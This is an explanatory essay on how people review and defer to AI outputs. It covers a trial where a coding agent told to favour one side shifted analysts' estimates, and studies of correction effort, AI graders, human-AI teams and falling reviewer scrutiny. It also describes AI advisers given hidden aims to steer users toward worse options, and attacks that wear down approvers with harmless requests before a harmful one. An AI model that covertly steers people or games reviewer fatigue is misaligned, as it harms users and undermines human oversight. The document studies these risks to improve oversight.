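The researchers also randomly assigned which final recommendation the agent favoured. Here the agent seemed to have much less influence. Among analysts whose agents favoured extending the service, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% of those whose agents opposed it. The estimated effect of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), but with only about 25 analysts in each group, a real effect of that size would often fail to reach significance.

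Another planned analysis tested whether the agent could push analysts into a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, again not significant (p = 0.110). The researchers attribute these weaker results to analysts having little left to judge once they had an estimate, since it was either above or below the board's threshold.

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service from the coin flips on the four analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, and it covers at most 50 recommendations, so the 82% could easily be several points too high or too low. The mechanism is easy to see, however, given how far each choice moved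 the estimate.

A board worried about AI influence would probably look at the final recommendation, since that decision has consequences. It would find that the agent's opinion on the recommendation had made a modest difference and that the analyst had followed her own numbers. Turner, who writes about data science, worries about analyses like this, in which the code and calculations are correct but the result depends on judgement calls that the author barely considered. A reviewer looking for errors would find nothing to correct.

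### Would an ordinary agent do this?

The trial's most serious limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". Without that instruction, an agent might present both options, and analysts might then split more evenly. The 86% is best read as an estimate of what happens when an agent argues for one side, not of how often analysts defer to Claude Code in daily use.

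Herdağdelen and colleagues checked whether the agent had preferences of its own by running it repeatedly without an assigned lean. KIberblick reports that it made the same five choices in 91% of the runs. An agent choosing at random would produce any particular set of five about 3% of the time. So the ordinary agent has a very consistent lean, although these runs don't show how hard it would argue for that lean with a human analyst.

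*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* similarly found that repeated runs of one coding agent produced a narrower range of methods than human teams had used on the same question. When the researchers gave two agents an anti-immigration belief of the kind that had shifted human estimates, the agents changed some of their choices, but their average estimates did not detectably move. Telling an agent what one believes may therefore do little to align its analysis with that belief. This could be useful if the agent is supposed to be objective, but it also means that the agent will tend to make its usual choices whoever is using it.

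The other limitations mostly concern how well the result generalises. The researchers used one task with synthetic data. The analysts were all new to farming, and just under a third had two years' experience or less. An agricultural economist would have firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity, and would presumably defend them better. Nobody's livelihood depended on the answer. An analyst who expected to justify each choice to the board might have asked the agent more questions.

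The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most impressive one, so registering late weakens that protection. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which would probably appear under almost any reasonable analysis, but it matters more for results near the threshold for statistical significance. Anthropic also makes the agent it was testing, though a company is unlikely to invent a finding that its customers defer to its product instead of using their own judgement.

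The company does have an obvious interest in the trial's other comparison, which was with 11 further analysts who chose to do the task without AI. Markers who did not know which group each analysis came from found serious flaws of method or code in 6 of the 11 unaided analyses (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The unaided analysts also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

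A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 11 people in one group. But the researchers did not randomly assign who used the AI agent. People who turn down an agent may differ from those who accept one in how well they code, how recently they have practised or how much they care about the task, and any of these could account for some of the gap. The agent very probably did prevent some errors, since it is good at checking code and applying standard methods correctly, but we don't know how many.

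If even half of that benefit is real, a firm that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would get more invalid analyses. But a firm that used the agent would notice the benefit much more easily than the loss of independence. A manager who audited the work for mistakes would find fewer after the agent arrived, and would have no reason to ask who had chosen the measure of productivity.

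### Whose recommendation was it?

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. Although they remembered most of their decisions accurately, 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

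Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in the recommendation as those who went against it at least once. Their confidence averaged 71 and 73 respectively, on a scale where 0 meant that the recommendation was no better than a coin toss and 100 meant that the analyst would stake a professional reputation on it.

People anchored, and denied it, long before they reviewed AI outputs. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents and students information about houses for sale, with listing prices they had altered. According to The Transmitter, the estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listing price shifted their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood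 and their professional judgement.

Experience may have made the estate agents less able to recognise what had influenced their valuations. A student who values a house at close to the listing price has little else to cite as a reason, but an estate agent can always find something about the kitchen or the street that supports the figure, and may sincerely believe the figure came from that. The analysts in the farming trial could find reasons even more easily, because the AI agent supplied a professional justification with each suggestion.

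Still, the figures of 77% and 15% are weaker evidence of unawareness than they look. Analysts only had to explain why one option was better than the other. An analyst who answered "Yield per hectare doesn't depend on fuel prices" answered fully, and may have known where she first read it. People don't normally credit a colleague for every argument they come to accept. There are also only so many good reasons for weighting farms equally, so some analysts would have given the same ones without using the agent. Comparing their answers with those of analysts who worked alone would show how much of the overlap was coincidence, but only 11 worked alone, which is too few for that comparison.

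The ownership ratings are similarly ambiguous. They concerned the recommendation, on which the agent had fairly little direct influence. An analyst who saw that an estimate of 1% was below the threshold and recommended closing the service had good reason to call the recommendation hers. She may not have realized that the estimate would have been 6% if a coin had landed differently. Nearly half of the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own.

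So the trial shows that readers could not detect the agent's influence from the analysts' explanations. It is less certain whether the analysts themselves were unaware of it, but that may not matter much to an organisation that relies on written justifications. An analyst who had weighed both options and one who had simply copied the agent's case would both give good reasons on a form with the question "Why did you choose this method?"

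Asking people whether the AI served them well does not work much better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. The researchers gave each problem four options and designed one to be the best. Some advisers had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a worse option, and some of these also used established influence tactics.

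In the financial problems, the adviser's hidden aim raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 86.8% of participants called one type of misaligned adviser helpful and 78.9% called the other helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The lower ratings suggest a few people sensed something wrong but most did not, even though these problems, unlike the farming analysis, had a best answer they could have found.

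### Persuasion and deference

The agent gave its arguments openly, in writing, to people who were qualified to dispute them, so Alex Imas of Google DeepMind (quoted in 新智元) seems wrong to call the farming result a classic case of subliminal manipulation. If an analyst read that yield per hectare leaves out what the crop cost to grow, thought about it and agreed, she did what reasonable people do with a colleague's argument. On this view, the 86% measures how good the arguments were, and calling it deference insults analysts who were willing to listen.

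The coin flips weaken this defence without defeating it. If the coin had landed the other way, most of the same analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite conclusion. Had they been weighing the two cases against each other, the stronger one should have won more often than not, whichever side the agent took. But they mostly heard only one case, and each can be good on its own terms, since yield per hectare isolates what the land produced and yield per unit of cost captures what the farmer gained. The analysts may have assessed the argument in front of them well, and their mistake was to decide without asking for the other one.

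A persuaded analyst responds to the content of the agent's argument and would not have been moved by a feeble one, whereas a deferring analyst responds to the fact that the agent recommended something and would have gone along with a feeble argument or none. An experimenter could separate the two by randomising the argument as well as the lean, giving some analysts a strong case, others a weak one and others a bare recommendation. If 80% of decisions followed the bare recommendation, the arguments would have had little effect. Herdağdelen and colleagues told every agent to make the strongest case it could, so their trial can't distinguish persuasion from deference, as they acknowledge.

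The analysts' written comments afterwards don't show whether they were persuaded or deferred, because an analyst could repeat the agent's argument either because it had convinced her or because she needed to fill in the box. The 39% of decisions on which analysts took no position and asked about no alternative look more like deference, but some of those analysts may have read the agent's case carefully and agreed without saying so.

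*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)* separates agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it. The researchers built three AI advisers from each participant's values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons behind it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants compared the advisers' responses to eight everyday dilemmas and chose which they would rather ask. They then decided whether they would consult each adviser on new tasks, let it draft a message for them to review or let it act on their behalf. People who care only about getting the answer they want should like the first two advisers equally, whereas people who attend to reasons, and so could be persuaded by an argument, should prefer the first.

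Some of the farming analysts may have accepted the agent's measure of productivity because they thought either measure was fine, rather than because they were persuaded or deferring, and saved their effort for other decisions. A programmer might similarly let an agent name a variable "total" when she would have called it "sum", because she doesn't care which name it uses. This is sensible when the choice makes no difference. But the choice of measure could decide whether the cooperative kept its advice service, and an analyst could have found that out by asking the agent to run the analysis both ways.

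The distinction matters a great deal when judging the analyst, because one who listened to an argument and accepted it did little wrong, while one who never read it was careless. It matters much less to a board that wants her judgement as a check on the agent's. Suppose the board hires a second analyst to confirm the first one's recommendation, and both have worked with an agent that favours yield per hectare. If the agent honestly persuaded both, their signatures and sincere explanations still give the board only one opinion about how to measure a farm.

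## The cost of disagreeing, and reviewers who correct too much

Agreeing with an AI system usually takes less work than disagreeing with it. On many approval screens, a reviewer can accept an output with one click, but to reject it she has to type a correction, give a reason or wait for another attempt. This extra work can lead her to catch fewer errors, even if she trusts the AI no more than she would trust a colleague.

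### How extra work lets errors through

Suppose a clerk checks figures that an AI system has copied from company reports, and has a rough idea of the probability *p* that each one is wrong. Let *V* be what it is worth to her to catch a wrong figure, *L* what she loses by changing a right one, and *c* the extra effort of rejecting. Rejecting is worthwhile for her when *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, which means when

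*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*V* + *L*)

If *V* and *L* are both worth ten minutes of her time and rejecting takes no extra effort, she rejects any figure she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting takes four extra minutes, the threshold rises to 14/20, or 70%, and she now approves every figure she thinks is between 50% and 70% likely to be wrong. She is less willing to reject figures, although she can tell right ones from wrong ones as well as before.

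*V* is the value to the clerk of catching an error, not the value to the people who will use the figures. If she earns a fixed fee per figure and never hears about mistakes, *V* may be close to zero, and having to type for a few seconds could be enough to stop her from rejecting anything.

The higher threshold also has a benefit, because some of the figures she no longer rejects were right. If she has to enter a replacement, she must look for one, and may find that the AI's figure was right. So requiring a correction should make reviewers catch fewer errors but also change fewer correct figures, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

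### Ten tables of emissions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) tested this with 2,784 American crowdworkers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether the claim above each table was correct. A typical claim was "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". ("Scope 3" covers indirect emissions such as business travel.) The researchers had prepared the claims by hand, imitating mistakes that language models make on this task.

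The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they flagged a claim as wrong, while the other half only had to flag it. The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI would last. And half of the participants could win a bonus for accuracy. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four claims were wrong and three were right.

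Participants who had to enter a correction flagged fewer claims. They accepted more of the wrong ones, which the researchers call undercorrection, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants (p = 0.028). The requirement made no difference to accuracy in a regression that controlled for age, sex, attitudes to AI and other factors.

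Beck and colleagues plot the rates of undercorrection and overcorrection without giving the numbers, but the accuracy figures limit how the two can have changed. With four wrong claims and three right ones, a rise of one percentage point in undercorrection offsets a fall of 1.33 points in overcorrection. If the requirement led people to accept another 3% of the wrong claims, overcorrection must have fallen by about 4 points for accuracy to stay the same, or by nearly 9 points for accuracy to rise by two.

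The researchers emphasise the extra errors that people accepted, but the requirement did not reduce overall accuracy. Its value depends on what happens to a flagged figure. If a second person checks it, an unnecessary flag takes a few minutes to resolve, whereas a missed error stays in the data. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the figures and another should correct them, so that nobody gets extra work by objecting. If the reviewer's own value goes straight into the database, though, an unnecessary correction does as much harm as a missed error, and it seems reasonable to make people find the right value before they object.

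Participants' knowledge mattered much more than how much they had to type. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values the AI had taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that broke the counting rules shown on every screen. They also rejected correct answers. One claim about BlackBerry was correct, but 79% of participants rejected it. Recognizing that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

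### Bonuses, attitudes and pressure

The bonus had no consistent effect. The most accurate 10% received £0.75, which averages 7.5p per participant on top of a £1.95 fee. This is weak evidence about incentives in general, since few people would work much harder for an extra 4%. The participants may also have been trying hard already but not known the counting rules.

People who began with three wrong claims judged the other seven about as well as people who began with three right ones. Ten tables may be too few for trust to build up, and participants who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

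Attitudes to AI predicted performance best. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong claims, although they also rejected more right ones. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

The experiment doesn't show that an organisation needs sceptical reviewers. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful in general. The experiment also favoured suspicion, because four of the seven claims were wrong. Rejecting everything would have scored 57%, and accepting everything 43%. If a system is right 95% of the time, reviewers who readily reject its outputs would mostly change correct figures to wrong ones.

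The effect of workload and time pressure on this trade-off is less clear. Reviewers with other work waiting lose more by stopping to write a correction, so they should reject fewer outputs on busy days, even when using the same screen. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more on AI suggestions when they had less time, which fits the finding that pathologists relied more on the AI under a countdown. In the emissions task, people who took longer overall accepted fewer wrong claims but also rejected more right ones. This is only a correlation, but extra time may make people more suspicious as well as more careful.

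Accountability could make reviewers check more carefully or agree more often. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors, which suggests that reviewers check more when they feel answerable for the result. But a bank that requires loan officers to justify disagreeing with the AI, and never agreeing with it, gives them another reason to agree. Beck and colleagues raise this case as a question for future research. A bank could avoid the problem by asking for reasons on a random sample of decisions, whether or not the officer agreed with the AI.

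### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Sometimes people defer even when disagreeing takes no extra work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The list showed either four right answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the 5 too harsh, or one, which made the fair mark 2 and the 5 too lenient. The researchers randomised whether the 5 came from a colleague or an AI grader. Every teacher had to enter a mark, so agreeing saved no effort.

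| Mark of 5 out of 10 | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The unadjusted increase was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient mark, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant.

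So the teachers did not correct the AI too much. They corrected it too little when its mark was harsh, and treated it about the same as a colleague when its mark was lenient. The label also mattered less than the mark. The 5 was three points from the fair mark in every case, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average, even with the list in front of them. Some of this may have been deliberate, since teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade.

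It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues argue that a strict AI seems competent, and attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. The teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, and may have adjusted the ratings to justify it. They also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

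The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Each teacher judged only one piece of work, with no deadline, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers with many scripts to mark by a deadline might defer to the AI more, or might tire of it and ignore it.

### Trusting the machine too little

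Much older evidence shows people rejecting good advice from machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts were especially likely to choose a human forecaster over it, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

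Some of this might be reasonable, because an algorithm that gets one case wrong will probably get similar cases wrong, whereas a person may have had a bad day. But that is a poor reason to abandon an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes overall. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could slightly modify its forecasts. Letting reviewers edit outputs may therefore keep them from giving up on a useful system, although each edit could also make a good output worse.

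However, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer research and found that aversion to AI was small on average (a standardised difference of −0.21) and varied with the type of AI and what it was for. According to MIT Sloan, another analysis of more than 160 studies found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. These findings are mostly about preferences, which don't always match behaviour. The Greek teachers were reluctant on average to let AI grade, but they still deferred to its harsh marks.

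Radiologists can underuse AI without rejecting it outright. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, which is a mistake when both come from the same image.

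### Pairs that do worse than one of their members

A person reviewing an AI's outputs may do worse than the AI alone if they accept too many wrong outputs and reject too many right ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

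People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54), but when the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used similar procedures for different tasks:

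| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The participants could barely recognise a fake review, so they presumably couldn't tell when the AI had misjudged one. They knew more about birds, and apparently could tell when the AI had got one wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks in the meta-analysis where people were better may also have differed in other ways.

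The comparison with "the better of the two" is also rather demanding. An organisation often doesn't know in advance which will do better, and choosing the better one after seeing the results tends to favour whichever was lucky. In small experiments this would make the combination look somewhat worse than it is, though probably not by enough to explain a *g* of −0.54.

The update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and almost entirely new experiments. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so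 individual entries may be wrong. Still, the overall pattern closely matches the one the researchers had found by hand.

There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed the model alone. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. In the *AutoAnalysis* data, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is not how per-item approval works.

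Reviewers may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentatively better results where participants learned the outcomes of their decisions. Most of the experiments lacked features like this, so they may underestimate how well people could do with practice. But many workplaces lack them too, and a clerk who approves an emissions figure may never learn whether it was right.

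### When deferring is right

Whose answer a reviewer follows matters only when she and the AI disagree. To find out whether she should defer, an organisation can record her answer before she sees the AI's, then count how often each was right when they disagreed. If the AI was right more often, and she can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she should follow the AI on all of them.

The AI and the reviewer are right or wrong together whenever they agree, so whichever is more accurate overall is also more accurate where they disagree. But including the items they agree on makes the gap look smaller. On a set of knee scans in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), the AI was right 80% of the time overall and the radiologists 76%. Where they disagreed, the AI was right 56% of the time and the radiologists 44%.

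The same method shows whether a reviewer's overrides improve accuracy. Suppose the choice is between two answers and she changes the AI's answer only when her own was different. Each override then adds one correct answer if the AI was wrong and removes one if it was right, so she is more accurate than the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. Campagner and colleagues call this condition "Human Correction". They prove that, when the AI is more accurate than the person alone, the pair is more accurate than either if and only if this condition holds.

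They then examined seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. The table below shows how the clinicians handled disagreements with the AI in five of these datasets.

| Task | Disagreements | AI was right | Clinician kept own answer | Kept answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 507 | 56% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 256 | 68% | 68% | 41% |
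| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 1,510 | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 931 | 57% | 74% | 49% |
| Colorectal lesions | 2,572 | 42% | 47% | 79% |

In the first four tasks, the clinicians would have done better by always following the AI. On the knee scans, the radiologists corrected the AI too much. They rejected a right AI answer in favour of their own wrong one 238 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times. These counts suggest the opposite of the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suspect, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The radiologists had answered first, which may have made them more stubborn, and the AI in all four tasks was simulated.

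The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions with a real AI system were much better at choosing when to overrule it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about half the time, and 79% of those answers were right. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI.

A weaker reviewer can also improve on a stronger AI's results if she can recognise which disagreements she is likely to be right about. Suppose an AI is right on 940 of 1,000 yes-or-no items and a reviewer on 800, and they disagree on 236. The AI is right on 188 of those and the reviewer on 48, so she should generally defer. But if 40 of the disagreements involve documents the AI wasn't given, she might be right on 36 of them. If she overrules the AI on those 40 and defers on the other 196, together they will get 972 items right. The same approach could have helped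 with the emissions tables, where people might sensibly trust their own judgment on a misplaced digit but not on the counting rules.

The 50% threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If wrongly approving a deletion does ten times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, the formula for the clerk's decision gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, before counting the effort of rejecting. A reviewer who was right in only one override out of ten would still do slightly more good than harm, although an organisation that judged her by accuracy alone would tell her to stop overriding.

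The test also needs enough disagreements. If the AI was right in 12 out of 20, the evidence is weak, since a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 20 flips about a quarter of the time. As with a catch rate, somebody has to establish the correct answers, so the test can't settle judgement calls such as how to measure a farm's productivity. The AI's record on factual questions gives the analyst no reason to adopt its preferences on those calls.

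## How scrutiny falls over a long run of approvals

A reviewer who examines her first ten outputs closely may barely glance at the two-hundredth. At least four processes could cause this. She may have learned from a run of correct outputs that the system deserves more trust. She may be subject to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. She may have habituated to the permission prompt, responding less to it because it keeps appearing without consequence. Or she may be tired. An approval log looks much the same in each case.

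| Process | What should make scrutiny fall | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | A long record of correct outputs | Seeing the system make an error |
| Low-prevalence effect | Very few errors among the items | A run of items with many errors |
| Habituation | Prompts that all look alike | A prompt that looks different |
| Fatigue | Long hours or a heavy workload | Rest |

If one programmer approves 100 commands in an hour and another spreads them over a week, they should end up trusting the agent about equally, but the first should be more tired. Redesigning the approval prompt should help a programmer who has habituated to it, but not one who has concluded, perhaps correctly, that the agent rarely makes mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats fatigue as a problem of workload and scheduling, separate from the training that reviewers need. In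 practice, several of these processes probably operate at once.

### When checking less is rational

Learned trust is the only one of the four that can be entirely sensible. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that checking finds the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a programmer needs four minutes to check a command properly, her check finds 60% of errors, and an error she misses takes 500 minutes to repair. If 2% of commands are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 minutes of repair time, more than the four it takes. If 1% are wrong, it saves 3 minutes and isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is 4/300, or about 1.3%. If a new version of the agent cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, she may therefore be right to stop checking.

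Slightly more errors can therefore get through when the agent improves. At an error rate of 2%, her checks miss 40% of the errors, so 0.8% of commands run with an undetected error. At 1%, she no longer checks, so 1% of commands do, although the time she saves makes up for the extra errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds something similar in a model where the reviewer chooses how many minutes to spend on each check. As the AI improves, a reviewer who knows its true error rate spends less time checking, and the share of finished work that contains an error stays the same until the AI is good enough for her to stop checking altogether.

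Nobody tells her the error rate. If she has checked forty commands and found nothing wrong, the rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would need about 224 checks that found no errors to be confident that the rate was below her threshold of 1.3%, assuming her checks catch every error. If they catch only 60%, she would need about 370, and most people would stop checking long before that.

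Stopping a review too early can lose more time than it saves. In one of Lijo's examples, where an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold saves about 12 minutes of review time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, after counting the time spent dealing with the extra errors. A reviewer who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses only 7 minutes.

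The rule also fails when *p* changes without the reviewer noticing. Once she stops checking, she stops measuring the error rate. If a software update raises that rate from 1% to 10%, each check would save 30 minutes, but she has no reason to resume until an error does visible damage. She could protect herself by checking a few commands at random even when the rule doesn't call for it.

Sometimes *p* may rise because she has stopped checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. An attacker who can influence an agent's requests could send a long series of harmless ones before the harmful one. A reviewer who relied on the record would be least careful when the harmful request arrived.

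Rare but very large losses cause a different problem. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 each take 100 minutes to repair, and the other one destroys a database that takes 400,000 minutes to rebuild, or more than three years of one person's work. The average loss is about 500 minutes, so at an error rate of 2% checking is still worthwhile. But the disaster happens only about once in 50,000 commands. A programmer who has never experienced it will probably estimate *L* at 100 minutes from the errors she has seen, value a check at 1.2 minutes and stop checking.

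Even if she knew the correct average, the rule would treat the lost database as damage she could spread over thousands of successful commands. A company that would go bankrupt from the loss can't do that. Applying one average to every command is also a mistake. Listing a folder's contents may never be worth a check, while deleting the folder may be worth one even if the agent gets only one deletion in 500 wrong.

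### Reviewers of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for declining scrutiny among people who review AI agents' code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and a human reviewer can approve a request, ask for changes or just comment. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests.

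The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

General leniency probably doesn't explain the rise, because approval of human-written code for the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests also stayed about the same size, so the reviewers weren't simply getting smaller changes to read.

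Yu and colleagues favour habituation over learned trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because people usually comment on code when they find a problem, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which counts against the idea that the agents had improved. But reviewers who also assign the agent its work may have learned to give it clearer instructions, and so received better code as they gained experience.

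The reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Most of that was probably time in a queue rather than reading, which suggests that workload had grown. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the code got better, and acknowledge that if it did, the rise in approvals could have been rational. Planted errors would have helped to answer this. A reviewer who checks less will catch fewer of them even if she has good reason to check less, but a researcher could compare her catch rate with the real error rate to see whether she was checking too little.

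### When errors are rare

Some of the best evidence on rare targets comes from visual search, in which people look for a particular object among others. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises the classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

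In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later tested this in a hospital. They gradually added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed an average of 12%.

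In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to a specialist. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment and may have behaved differently for other reasons. But one would expect them to try harder when they thought a real patient's health was at stake.

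When targets are rare, what mostly changes is how much evidence people want before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in that threshold (*g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), but no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other items. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

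A higher threshold is partly reasonable. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in mammograms with cancer as in those without. A patient with the shadow has a 91% chance of having cancer if half of all patients have it, but a 9% chance if only 1% do. A radiologist should therefore be less sure that the shadow indicates cancer in the clinic than in the experiment. Whether the radiologist should still report it depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary follow-up, and for most patients a 9% chance would be well worth investigating.

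This differs from fatigue. In older vigilance research, people watched for brief signals that they could miss if their attention lapsed, but, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Extra time doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce them, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also led to more false alarms.

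Extra reviewers may not help if low prevalence affects them all in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. When most reviewers are likely to get an item wrong, a majority vote is even more likely to get it wrong. Letting a single objection stop an item should catch more harmful items, but would also stop more harmless ones.

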